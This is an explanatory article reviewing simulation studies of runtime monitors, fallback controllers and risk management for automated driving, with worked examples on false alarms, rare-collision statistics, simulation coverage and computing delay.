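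A vehicle can avoid collisions and still fail to complete its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulates a faulty planner that skips required checkpoints, enters restricted areas or uses up the remaining fuel budget. With a conventional Simplex monitor, 44 percent of 108 trips succeeded, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that predicted whether each command would still let the vehicle finish its trip raised the success rate to 73 percent.

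A third monitor checked only whether the vehicle was breaking a mission rule at that moment. It detected 41 percent of the infeasible trips and activated the fallback about 30 times per trip, but the success rate stayed at 44 percent. Tsai and Hariri found that it often intervened when the trip was already in serious trouble.

### When to switch back

The vehicle should return to normal driving only when the evidence is clearly better than it was at the handover. If a single threshold governed both the handover and the return, a monitor score hovering around it would make the car alternate between 52 and 38 km/h. Alternating between two controllers can even make a vehicle unstable when each controller is stable by itself.

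*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) demonstrates a stricter threshold for returning control to the neural network, using a motor-driven arm that balances a pendulum. An instability index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller can recover. The simple controller takes over at 1, and the neural network regains control only below 0.1. Strictly, the monitor should check the predicted next state, because one bad command could push the pendulum out of the recoverable region. The researchers omitted this check because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious.

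A waiting time has a similar effect, but false alarms can then keep the car in the fallback too long. Suppose a monitor checks 20 images a second and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, at random. If one alarm triggers the handover, the car leaves normal driving after 5 seconds on average. If it may return only after 5 seconds without an alarm, it waits 8.7 seconds on average and spends 63 percent of its time in the fallback. Requiring three alarms in a row before the handover reduces false handovers to about one every 14 hours and delays a justified handover by only a tenth of a second. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because one odd object, such as an unfamiliar sign, can cause false alarms in many successive images.

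The fallback can also remove the symptom that triggered it. If the car slows down because of blurred images, the lower speed may reduce the blur enough that the monitor no longer detects a problem, but the blur returns when the car speeds up. Before returning to normal driving, the vehicle therefore has to estimate whether the network would work at the higher speed, not just whether it works now.

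### Stopping

Nesti and colleagues also tested a small rover that slows down before it stops. It limits its speed to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and to 1 m/s in a closer one. In the innermost zone it stops, and a human must acknowledge the stop before the neural network may drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the rover triggered a stop within the 100 milliseconds between two lidar scans. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

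An unnecessary stop can injure someone. Suppose the automated car is driving at 52 km/h and another car is following 15 m behind at the same speed. The other driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the other car hits it at about 24 km/h. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the gap never falls below 9 m. Full braking is right when a pedestrian is in the way, but a loss of confidence in the neural network that processes camera images usually justifies only the gentler stop.

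Braking can be dangerous even when there is no traffic behind the vehicle. Wolf describes an off-road vehicle that is climbing a slope when it detects a previously hidden obstacle. The collision avoidance system slows the vehicle, which loses traction, starts to slide and may roll over. According to Wolf, an expert driver might accept the collision and bring the vehicle to a safe state once the terrain allows it. A fallback that can only brake cannot do this.

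## What simulation studies report about safety

An intervention can prevent one collision and cause another, for instance when a car brakes hard with another vehicle close behind. To find out whether a system makes driving safer overall, researchers have to run the same traffic with and without it. Simulators work well for this because they can replay a scene exactly, but many published results do not include the comparison.

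### Correlation, warning and prevention

Published results are of three kinds:

- *Correlation*: the risk estimate is higher in drives that are more likely to end in a collision. Hartsell and colleagues showed this for ReSonAte, and they list using the estimate to trigger a response as future work.
- *Timely warning*: the alarm comes early enough for the vehicle to react. Cheng and colleagues measured how many dangerous moments EvoEye recognised, not how many collisions the car then avoided.
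- *Prevention*: the vehicle acts on the alarm or the estimate, and fewer drives end in a collision than without it.

A monitor's safety benefit can be measured only by the collisions it prevents. Suppose 20 of 100 simulated drives end in a collision. A monitor warns of 18 of these collisions, but 4 warnings come too late, so braking prevents 14. The monitor also raises false alarms in 8 of the 80 harmless drives, and in one of them the car behind runs into the braking vehicle. Collisions fall from 20 to 7, a 65 percent reduction, although the monitor detected 90 percent of the original 20. Researchers who simulated only the 20 dangerous drives would miss the collision that the monitor caused.

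To measure how much a monitor improves safety, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) penalises each perception error the monitor misses, rather than counting collisions. The paper adds that unnecessary interventions make the perception system less available.

### Cruise control that depends on cameras

*Risk Monitoring and Mitigation for Automated Vehicles* (October 2023), a conference paper from Graz University of Technology, uses model predictive control to keep risk down. Its risk module worked with a camera-based cruise control system in simulations of tests from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, in which the car approaches a stationary target. In edge scenarios, the share of collisions avoided rose from 0 to 47 percent.

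More than half of those runs still ended in a collision. Every run without the module had crashed (the starting value of 0 percent), so the module could not make any of them worse. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that this kind of module can help a system that is already failing.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a similar driving function in more varied conditions. Two neural networks estimate the car's position in its lane, its heading and the distance to the car in front. The correction then works in three steps:

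1. Another network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true values from the simulator, generates a set of true states that could have led to the current estimate.
2. A risk formula selects the state in this set that is closest to an accident, such as leaving the lane or hitting the car in front.
3. The controller steers and brakes as if the selected state were the true one.

For example, if the camera networks estimate that the front car is 30 m ahead and the set contains distances from 22 to 33 m, the controller acts on the shortest, 22 m.

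Miao and colleagues simulated 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers in CARLA. They counted a run as unsafe if the car left its lane or hit the car in front.

| Source of the car's information | Safe runs in clear weather (of 9) | Safe runs in fog and rain (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values from the simulator | 9 | 45 |
| Camera networks alone | 9 | 0 |
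| Camera networks with correction | 9 | 33 |

The correction raised the number of safe runs from 9 to 42. Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe as long as the set always contains the true state. In the 12 runs that remained unsafe, the set did not always contain it. If the front car in the example is actually 18 m away, a controller that acts on 22 m brakes too late. On data from outside the network's training, its set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. Miao and colleagues note that any set learned from data can fail to contain the true state.

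The steering controller also matters, because some controllers evidently tolerate a gap in the set better than others. Nine of the 12 unsafe runs used one controller, three used a second and none used the third, although all three controllers received the same kind of correction.

Acting on the riskiest state is also easier to justify for distance than for steering. Braking as if the car ahead were 22 m away is safe if it is really 30 m away. But if the set of possible states includes positions on both sides of the lane centre, steering away from the left edge can take the vehicle out of its lane if it is really on the right.

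The corrected runs took 2.8 percent longer on average than runs with exact values. In the nine clear-weather runs, where the camera networks were safe without help, the average was 2.6 percent. These delays are small. However, the researchers had searched for five kinds of weather in which perception failed, so the increase from 9 to 42 shows what the correction can do in such weather, not how much it would reduce accidents in an ordinary mix of conditions.

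### AutoAgent0: stopping or driving around

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that supervises an existing driving network without retraining it. It has three parts:

- *Scene refinement*: a separate detector, which also uses lidar and radar, corrects the list of surrounding objects.
- *Rule check*: fixed rules score each planned trajectory for collisions, time to collision (TTC), progress and position on the road. The system rejects trajectories with a low score.
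- *Recovery planning*: if every trajectory fails, a vision-language model, which processes images and text, chooses from 15 prepared manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle in the next lane. The rule check must approve the manoeuvre, and the model can try again after a rejection. If nothing passes, the car brakes.

The main test, Fail2Drive, has 200 routes in CARLA. Half contain unfamiliar situations, and the other half are matching routes with familiar ones. A route counts as successful if the car finishes without a collision, traffic violation or timeout. The researchers added the parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a camera-only driving network.

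| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With rule check and scene refinement | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With all three parts | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| With all three parts and exact object data from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule check alone prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded, because a car that rejects a bad plan and has no alternative can only brake. Scene refinement improved both the collision and success rates. Recovery planning then made many more routes successful but almost tripled collisions, from 0.050 to 0.145 per route.

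The extra collisions come from moving while the car's perception of its surroundings is uncertain. Driving around a blockage brings the car closer to it and may take it into another lane, so an error that the car could have corrected while waiting at a distance can cause a collision.

*AutoAgent0* compares three language models facing the same blocked road. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, was wrong about how the blocking vehicle was moving and which side was clear to pass. It crept forward, swerved left and crept forward again, and the drive ended with a collision and a timeout. GPT-6 Astra was also wrong about the vehicle's movement, but it braked and waited. Once it detected that the vehicle was stationary, it passed on the right without a collision. Opus 5, the model used for the figures in the table, reversed after failed attempts to pass and then got past on the right.

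With exact object data, the full system still had 0.110 collisions per route, so perception errors explain only slightly more than a third of the increase in collisions over braking. The limits of the rule check may explain some of the rest. It rejects a plan for a predicted collision with a vehicle only if the collision would happen within 1.5 seconds or within the car's stopping time plus half a second, whichever is longer. Passing an obstacle takes about 6 seconds by default, and the car uses simpler checks once the manoeuvre has begun.

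The researchers also varied the minimum score that a trajectory needs. The counts below, for 34 routes, follow from the published rates.

| Minimum score | Collisions | Timeouts | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.43 (chosen setting) | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 22 |

Judged by collisions alone, the strictest setting is best, but more than a third of its routes end in a timeout. The differences in collisions are small, and a different setting could have the fewest in another sample of 34 routes.

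The benefit also depends on the driving network. The full system raised the success rate of UniAD, another camera-only network, from 32 to 69 percent. BridgeDrive, which already uses lidar, improved only from 85 to 90.3 percent. Almost all of its gain came on the unfamiliar routes, since it already succeeded on 95 percent of the familiar ones.

This pattern raises the question of how much of the gain comes from supervision and how much from better sensing. AutoAgent0 gives a camera-only network the benefit of lidar and radar, and of new pedestrian and static-obstacle detectors, which the researchers trained on CARLA data. They did not measure the detectors' contribution separately.

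On a second, photorealistic benchmark, run without the added detectors, SparseDriveV2's success rate rose from 48.8 to 63.6 percent. However, the share of driving that stayed within comfort limits on acceleration and turning fell from 93 to 76 percent.

In the Fail2Drive tests, the simulator also pauses while the language model chooses a manoeuvre. The median pause was 4.2 seconds, during which a real car at 52 km/h would travel 60 m. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results do not show protection during such a delay.

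### When the fallback is not enough

Even when a monitor detects a problem in time, the vehicle may have no way to avoid failure. Tsai and Hariri tested their predictive mission monitor in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator, where it raised the success rate to 73 percent. They then examined 30 trips that had failed despite the monitor. The fallback had already taken over in all 30, and the monitor had detected the mission problem late or not at all in only nine.

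Tsai and Hariri's fallback follows the lane and slows down, which does little to help a car that must change lanes in dense traffic to reach a checkpoint. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the failures. In 24 failures, the car also violated a driving-safety limit, such as the minimum distance to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. It is unclear from the published counts whether the fallback caused any of these violations or merely failed to prevent them. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the system needs stronger recovery manoeuvres and the ability to plan a new route.

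A monitor that predicted one step ahead activated the fallback about 17 times per trip, and 52 percent of trips succeeded. Predicting four steps ahead reduced this to about five activations per trip and raised the success rate to 72 percent, because the monitor intervened while the car could still recover. Predicting six or eight steps ahead brought almost no further improvement.

The researchers also ran trips without faults to measure unnecessary interventions. The monitor wrongly rejected 8 percent of feasible commands when it looked four steps ahead, 11 percent with six steps and 2 percent with eight. This irregular pattern is probably due to a small sample, since every success rate in the test is a multiple of one sixth.

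In the main experiment, the faulty commands came from a rule-based planner. Tsai and Hariri also tested a neural network trained to drive by reinforcement learning. Over 36 trips with faults, the network's success rate was 28 percent alone, 25 percent with a conventional safety monitor and 75 percent with their monitor. This suggests that their method also works with a learned component, but mission success is a broader measure than collisions, so these rates do not show how many accidents the monitor prevented.

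### Braking at the moment of the alarm

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) uses a counterfactual test, which replays drives that ended in a collision and changes one thing, in this case applying full braking from the moment of the monitor's alarm. The study simulated a one-tenth-scale F1TENTH racing car, about half a metre long, in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. The monitor supervises a model predictive controller rather than a neural network, so the study is relevant mainly for its method.

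At each step, the controller looks for the best way to hold its speed and lane while keeping its distance from other cars. The calculation also gives a multiplier for each safety constraint, which indicates how much the constraint interferes with the driving task. In a simplified case with the car heading straight for an obstacle,

multiplier = max(0, *a*ₜₐₛₖ − *a*ₛₐfₑ)

where *a*ₜₐₛₖ is the acceleration the task calls for and *a*ₛₐfₑ is the highest acceleration that safety allows. If the car wants to hold its speed (0 m/s²) but must brake at 3 m/s² or harder, the multiplier is 3. The monitor adds up the multipliers for all obstacles over the next 1.1 seconds and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its initial level.

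The sum measures how hard it is to escape, which distance alone does not. In six pairs of simulations, another car cut in with exactly the same movement relative to the controlled car. The alarm sounded every time a third car blocked the neighbouring lane and never when that lane was free.

Chahine and colleagues compared this monitor with 15 detectors based on predicted distances, time to collision and the braking required. They set all thresholds on 500 training scenarios, allowing false alarms in at most 10 percent of the harmless ones, and then ran 2,000 new scenarios with six crossing cars. The car collided in 316 of these, and in 309 of the collisions it could have avoided the crash by braking at the start of the scenario.

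| Which alarm came in time to brake | Collisions (of 309) |
|---|---|
| Both | 128 |
| Only the multiplier monitor | 85 |
| Only the distance-based detectors | 18 |
| Neither | 78 |

When the 85 collisions that only the new monitor had detected in time were rerun with full braking from the alarm onwards, the car avoided 82 of them (96 percent). This result is stronger evidence than a calculated deadline because the simulation includes tyre slip and steering delay.

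Braking on the alarm avoided 82 of the 85 collisions, but this does not show that the alarm's timing made the difference. In crossing traffic, a car that brakes at almost any moment reaches the crossing point later, when the other car may have gone. If braking at random moments avoided 70 of the 85 collisions, for example, the alarm's timing would account for only 12 of the 82. Chahine and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet run this comparison.

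The test also leaves out the harm false alarms could cause. If the monitor raised an alarm in 10 percent of the 1,684 scenarios without a collision, it would produce about 170 unnecessary alarms, compared with 213 timely ones. The researchers did not replay these scenarios with braking, so nobody knows whether a sudden stop would have put the car in the path of another.

The simulated car normally received the exact positions of the other cars. When all measurements were delayed by a tenth of a second, the number of collisions that braking could have prevented rose from 309 to 969. Real perception systems add delays and errors.

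### Testing the parts separately and together

No study in the table below compares monitoring alone, risk management alone and both together. Such a comparison would need four versions of the same car, including one with neither, on the same routes. Suppose the car had 40 collisions with neither, 25 with the monitor, 30 with risk management and 24 with both. The combination would prevent 16 collisions compared with neither, but only one more than the monitor alone. The test should also include a car with fixed, cautious speed limits, because driving slower everywhere also prevents collisions.

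*AutoAgent0* compares its full system with two simpler additions to SparseDriveV2 on 160 of the Fail2Drive routes. One brakes according to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and the other slows the car when the network's own scores indicate uncertainty.

| Version | Successful routes |
|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.8% |
| With RSS | 55.6% |
| With uncertainty monitor | 46.3% |
| With AutoAgent0 | 83.8% |

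These figures do not isolate the value of combining the RSS rule with the uncertainty monitor, because AutoAgent0 also has its own checks and manoeuvres. In addition, the simpler systems could replace the network's plan only with one that scored higher, on a scale that partly rewards progress. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the RSS rule triggered a braking request, but the network's plan scored higher, so the car drove on. Later braking did not prevent the collisions. In another scene, the uncertainty warning did not last for the three updates needed to trigger a response, and the car hit a pedestrian. A poor result can therefore reflect how the system responds to a warning as much as the warning itself.

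Bansal and colleagues compared safety responses in the CARLA driving simulator. When they hid an obstacle in the car's lane from the learned driving software, the car hit it in every run without a safety layer and never hit it with one. In a second experiment, the older safety layer braked so conservatively that the car got stuck, while the newer version released the throttle instead and the car finished the route safely. The comparison shows the value of a milder response, but it does not separate the effects of monitoring from those of risk management.

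Arshadizadeh and colleagues did isolate the effect of SafeML, but only on the risk estimate and not on collisions.

| Study | Parts tested | Kind of result | Baseline | Gain | False alarms or lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartsell and colleagues (ReSonAte) | Monitors, risk estimate | Correlation | Constant collision rate | Estimates follow collisions over 608 runs | No intervention, so no driving cost measured |
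| Arshadizadeh and colleagues (SafeML with a Bayesian network) | Monitor, risk estimate | Change in risk estimate | Same network without SafeML | Flags all 6 misread signs listed | Flags 2 of 4 correctly read signs |
| Stocco and colleagues (SelfOracle) | Monitor | Warning | Alarm rate in ordinary conditions | Predicts 77% of crashes and road departures | 1% false alarms |
| Cheng and colleagues (EvoEye) | Monitor | Warning | TTC, RSS and SelfOracle | Share of dangerous moments recognised is 15.2 (motorway) and 23.8 (junction) percentage points above the best baseline | 5% false alarms |
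| Antonante and colleagues | Consequence predictor, with failures already diagnosed | Warning | Worst-case reachability | Predicts 22 of 24 collisions; baseline 23 | Alarms in 5 of 76 harmless scenarios; baseline 71 |
| Fu and Chen | Risk estimate | Warning | Alert for any object within 10 m | Wrong decisions fall from 29 to 16 | Missed alerts rise from about 1 to 4 or 5 |
| Groß and colleagues | Uncertainty estimate, safety margin | Driving performance | Worst-case road friction | Following distance up to 29% shorter | Collisions not simulated |
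| Ulmen and colleagues (SINADRA with model predictive control) | Risk estimate, response | Driving performance | More conservative control | Less cautious driving without additional safety violations | Relies on occasional emergency braking |
| Chakraborty and colleagues (SPARQ) | Consequence predictor, response | Prevention | Same planner without SPARQ | Driving five times as safe | Planner performance 10% lower |
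| Xiong and colleagues (RiskMonitor) | Monitor, braking | Prevention | UniAD without the monitor | Collision rate falls from 63.9% to 23.7% | No ordinary traffic in the closed-loop test |
| Chen and colleagues (Simplex-Drive) | Monitor, simpler controller | Prevention | Learned controller alone | No safety violations in simulation | No loss of control performance |
| Bansal and colleagues | Safety layer, response | Prevention | Learned software alone | Collisions with a hidden obstacle fall from all runs to none | Slower than the learned software alone |
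| *Risk Monitoring and Mitigation for Automated Vehicles* | Risk monitor, response | Prevention | Cruise control without the module | Collisions avoided rise from 0% to 47% in edge scenarios | No figure in the abstract |
| Miao and colleagues | Uncertainty estimate, risk formula, response | Prevention | Camera networks alone | Safe runs rise from 9 to 42 of 54 | 2.8% longer than with perfect perception |
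| *AutoAgent0* | Scene refinement, rule check, recovery | Prevention | SparseDriveV2 alone | Collisions per route fall from 0.445 to 0.145 | About 20 recovery attempts per km; less comfort |
| Tsai and Hariri | Mission monitor, fallback | Mission success | Faulty planner without a monitor | Successful trips rise from 44% to 73% | 8% of feasible commands rejected at four steps |
| Chahine and colleagues | Monitor, braking | Warning and prevention | 15 distance-based detectors | Braking avoids 82 of 85 collisions that the baseline missed | Up to 10% false alarms allowed; their cost not tested |

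## What remains unproven for use on public roads

Some systems in the table had perfect results in simulation. Simplex-Drive committed no safety violations, and the car with Bansal and colleagues' safety layer never hit the hidden obstacle. These results are limited evidence of safety, because serious collisions are rare and a few hundred runs can easily miss them.

### Rare collisions and the rule of three

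If a car collides in a share *p* of its runs, the probability of *n* independent runs without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a collision rate of 0.5 percent and 600 runs, this is just under 5 percent. After 600 collision-free runs, researchers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 0.5 percent, but they cannot rule out 0.4 percent. In general, the 95 percent upper limit after *n* collision-free runs is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single collision in 600 runs raises the limit to about 0.8 percent.

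A limit of 0.5 percent still allows frequent collisions because the runs are short. If each lasts 20 seconds, like the scenarios of Antonante and colleagues, that rate means an average of one collision every 67 minutes. By comparison, the cut-in example at the beginning had a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 60 million hours without an injury, or about 3 billion km at 52 km/h.

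The rule also assumes independent runs. Suppose the 600 runs consist of 20 scenes with 30 small variations each, and all the variations of a scene end the same way. The test then contains no more information than 20 runs, and the limit rises to about 14 percent.

Developers can avoid much of this by testing the rare situation directly instead of waiting for it. In the cut-in example, the system reacted too late in one of every 10,000 cut-ins. To show that the rate is no higher than this, developers need about 30,000 cut-ins without a late reaction. Collecting them would take 3 million hours on the road, where one such cut-in occurs every 100 hours, but only 167 hours of simulated driving at 20 seconds each. They then multiply the rate of late reactions by how often such cut-ins happen in real traffic. This makes very low rates testable, but only if that frequency is correct and the list of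 situations includes everything that matters.

### Sifakis's objection to simulated mileage

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, argues that nobody can yet show that such a list is complete. *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Sifakis rejected an unnamed American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He said that simulated miles mean nothing unless the company relates them to real miles and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

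His more fundamental objection is that automated driving has no coverage criteria, meaning no accepted way to show that the tests include every dangerous kind of situation. Testers of conventional software can measure coverage by, for example, recording which branches of a program their tests have executed. This reveals little about a neural network, because it runs largely the same code for every image.

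Simulating more miles would not make up for situations the simulator leaves out. If 10 billion simulated miles without an accident were a random sample of real driving, the rule of three would put the accident rate at no more than one in 3.3 billion miles, with 95% confidence. But if the simulator never generates a child running out from behind a reversing van, even 100 billion miles would not show how the car handles that situation.

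Sifakis does not reject simulation itself. Since June 2026 he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to operate 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. Its project on picking up and dropping off passengers checks simulation results against tests with real vehicles. Sifakis estimates that a car has about 15 kinds of driving manoeuvre. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they must also verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres form 225 ordered pairs, not counting variations in weather or traffic.

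Developers who rely on simulation reply that road testing has even larger gaps. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), nobody can find every unusual situation on the road, and closed-loop simulation lets the company test some of the rarest before its cars encounter them. NVIDIA, which supplies computers and driving software to carmakers, says that road tests are hard to control or repeat and that some situations are too dangerous to stage, but it presents simulation as a complement to road testing.

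This is a good answer when the purpose is to find faults, because a simulated collision can reveal a fault even if the test is incomplete. The absence of collisions, however, is evidence only about the situations tested. Waymo also makes the stronger claim that it can "precisely measure the Driver's quality in any scenario". It can do so only in scenarios that a person or program has generated, and Sifakis's objection concerns the scenarios that have not been generated.

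### How many alarms would be real

A monitor makes so many checks that even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose it checks the camera network once a second and raises an alarm in 0.01 percent of harmless checks. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours, and the monitor catches 95 percent of these errors. In 100 hours, the monitor would raise an average of 36 false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so under 3 percent of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 380,000 checks.

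Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated uncertainty is often high enough to make the vehicle react too often, and they suggest combining estimates from several points in time. A consequence predictor can also cancel alarms that do not matter in the current situation. The table applies both ideas to the example. The figures for the consequence predictor come from Antonante and colleagues' test, in which their method raised alarms in 5 of 76 harmless scenarios and predicted 22 of 24 collisions.

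| Rule for reacting | False alarms in 100 hours | Dangerous errors caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 36 | 95% | 2.6% |
| Two alarms in a row, all errors independent | 0.004 | 90% | 99.6% |
| Two alarms in a row, half of the false alarms persist | 18 | 90% | 4.8% |
| Any alarm that passes the situation filter | 2.4 | 87% | 27% |
| Two alarms in a row, half persist, with filter | 1.2 | 83% | 41% |

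Waiting for a second alarm helps much less when false alarms persist, for example because of a dirty lens. It also delays the response by one second, during which a car at 52 km/h travels 14 m.

The situation filter helps more in the realistic cases, but it also cancels some justified alarms. With both methods together, the vehicle fails to react to 17 percent of dangerous errors, up from 5 percent. The filter would probably do worse on the road, because Antonante and colleagues gave their method nearly perfect information about each failure.

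False alarms may matter little if the car's response is mild. A passenger might hardly notice 36 brief reductions from 52 to 38 km/h in 100 hours, while 36 emergency stops would endanger the people in the cars behind. A mild response is enough when the road surface is doubtful, but not when the network has missed a pedestrian 15 m ahead, so alarms that trigger hard braking need much higher precision than the rest.

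Developers can measure the false alarm rate in ordinary driving. About 316 hours without a false alarm would support a rate of one in 380,000 checks. The detection rate is much harder to establish. To show that the monitor misses no more than 5 percent of dangerous errors, it must catch about 60 such errors in a row. At one error per 100 hours, collecting them takes 6,000 hours of driving, and developers must start again whenever an update changes the network's errors. Researchers therefore create the errors artificially, usually in a simulator.

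### From simulated to real sensor data

A simulated error is useful only if the monitor would react to the real one in the same way. Simulated images usually lack some of the noise, glare and dirt in real ones, and simulated lidar may not reproduce the false echoes from road spray. Such a difference is called a *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists sensor faults, unexpected weather and unbalanced training data among the causes of covariate shift.

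The shift from simulated to real images affects the monitor as well as the network. Suppose a monitor's scores for ordinary simulated images follow a normal distribution, and developers set the threshold so that 1 percent of these images trigger an alarm. If real images score one standard deviation higher on average, 9 percent of them will trigger an alarm.

Recalibrating the monitor with ordinary real drives, which are easy to collect, corrects the false alarm rate. It does not show whether the monitor still detects dangerous errors, because few real examples of such errors exist. The gap between simulated and real performance can be large. The consequence predictor SPARQ, for example, improved safety far less on real recordings than in simulation.

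Developers can make simulations more realistic by building them from real recordings. NVIDIA describes software that turns recorded sensor data into scenes in which other road users can react to the car. Such a scene should be most realistic along the path the recording vehicle drove. If the simulated car swerves into the next lane, the software has to estimate what the sensors would have measured there. Tests of interventions that move the car off the recorded path therefore depend on the least certain part of the reconstruction.

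Some evidence supports simple risk measures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the European Commission presented a test in October 2026 that used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers measured how well the distance to another vehicle and the time to collision (TTC) distinguished crashes from normal driving. A randomly chosen crash scored as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving with a probability of 0.883 using distance and 0.832 using TTC. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect measure would give 1.

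Both measures clearly correlate with real crashes, and plain distance did better than TTC. But the test does not show that using either measure would prevent crashes. It also does not show whether an alarm would have come early enough, or how the measures perform when a camera network supplies the distances and sometimes misses a vehicle.

### Blind spots that a network and its monitor share

A monitor is most useful when it fails in different situations from the network it checks. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a traffic sign detector for cars sold in Europe:

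- A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain.
- A rare European sign is inside the domain, but too few training images contain it.
- Another European sign appears in the training images, but the network never learned it because the developers chose settings that gave the best overall score.

A monitor that compares images with the training data has a good chance of detecting the Chinese sign and some chance of detecting the rare one. It will probably accept the third sign, because similar images were in the training data. Such a monitor is therefore likely to miss errors in cases that the training data covered but the network failed to learn. A monitor that is itself a neural network may miss other errors too. For example, if the people who labelled the training images overlooked pedestrians behind windscreen reflections, a network and a monitor that both learned from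 those labels may also overlook them.

Even a small overlap between the causes of network and monitor failures matters. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the monitor fails to notice 5 percent of these misses, whatever their cause, one pedestrian in 20,000 goes undetected by both. If a fifth of the misses have a cause that always defeats the monitor, and it fails to notice 5 percent of the rest, about one pedestrian in 4,200 goes undetected.

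These joint failures are also hard to find afterwards because they leave no alarm in the vehicle's records, so an operator who reviewed every alarm from a fleet would still miss them.

The usual remedy is to use different types of sensor. Sifakis told 肖 that a vehicle relying on one type cannot guarantee safe perception, and Waymo also considers the combination of cameras, lidar and radar essential. But different sensors do not help if the software interpreting their data makes the same mistaken assumption for all of them, for instance that a pedestrian is always upright.

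A second remedy is to examine drives afterwards. Waymo uses a separate AI system, the Waymo Critic, to look for undesirable behaviour on the road and in simulation. Such a review can use information that came too late for the car to act on. For example, if a cyclist becomes visible only after the car has passed, the later images can show that the car missed someone earlier, but the review cannot find a person whom no sensor recorded.

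### Computing delay

Monitoring is supposed to let a car drive faster, but the time it takes lowers the speed it can permit. The longer the car from the stopping-distance example waits for a monitor before braking, the slower it must drive to stop within 20 m, and this speed falls quickly.

| Added delay | Permitted speed on a dry road |
|---|---|
| None | 52 km/h |
| 0.3 seconds | 45 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 42 km/h |
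| 0.68 seconds | 39 km/h |

With a delay of about two thirds of a second, the car drives no faster than one that always assumes a wet road. Task-aware risk estimation took 0.29 seconds on a desktop computer, excluding the time needed to diagnose the failure or brake.

In a good design, however, the car brakes at once for every pedestrian that the main network detects, without waiting for the monitor, which runs in parallel. The monitor's delay then matters only for pedestrians the network misses. Slow monitors can still track gradual changes such as rain or a dirty lens, while faster ones detect missed objects.

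Faster computers will also help, but safety depends on the longest delay, not the average. If a monitor usually takes 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes 500 because other programs need the processor, engineers have to plan for 500. In June 2026, NVIDIA described an in-vehicle software platform with a scheduler that makes the timing of programs predictable. Many published studies measure only average times, often on hardware not used in cars. In the *AutoAgent0* tests, the simulator paused while the language model was working.

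### Whether a risk model may carry safety responsibility

Even with good measurements, engineers would still have to decide whether the vehicle may depend on a learned risk model. Schneider and colleagues treat the safety integrity of such models as an open research question and leave final responsibility to a conventional last layer. They describe work on dynamic risk management as a whole as "just at the beginning".

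Supporters of combining dynamic risk management with real-time monitoring of neural networks argue that a vehicle can learn much while driving that engineers cannot know in advance, so it need not always assume the worst. They believe future systems could be much safer than today's.

The admission is compatible with the case as long as the risk model only makes the car more careful than the last layer requires. If the car uses a low risk estimate to drive at 52 km/h instead of 39, its safety depends on that estimate, and the admission conflicts with the case.

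One possible solution is to require conventional evidence for raising the speed limit and allow the learned components only to lower it. For example, a safety certificate might permit 52 km/h after a simple measurement of tyre grip. But that measurement covers only the road under the car, and the danger may be a wet patch 20 m ahead. This design would be easier to approve, but it would lose the ability to anticipate road conditions that makes dynamic risk management attractive.

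In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) question whether AI is the main obstacle. They argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open environment, because developers cannot foresee every situation, whether they write rules by hand or train a network. Neural networks add further problems because engineers cannot follow their calculations and a slight change in the input can alter the output considerably.

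If Nolte and colleagues are right, replacing a learned risk model with written rules makes it easier to inspect but does not make it complete. This weakens the argument that only conventional software deserves trust, but it does not strengthen the case for trusting a learned model, which is also incomplete and is harder to inspect.

### Standards and regulations

The standards require a vehicle to handle failures while driving, but they define failure differently. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. According to NVIDIA's summary, a driver-assistance system must detect a failure and return control to the driver, while a more highly automated vehicle must continue to operate safely and reach a minimal risk condition.

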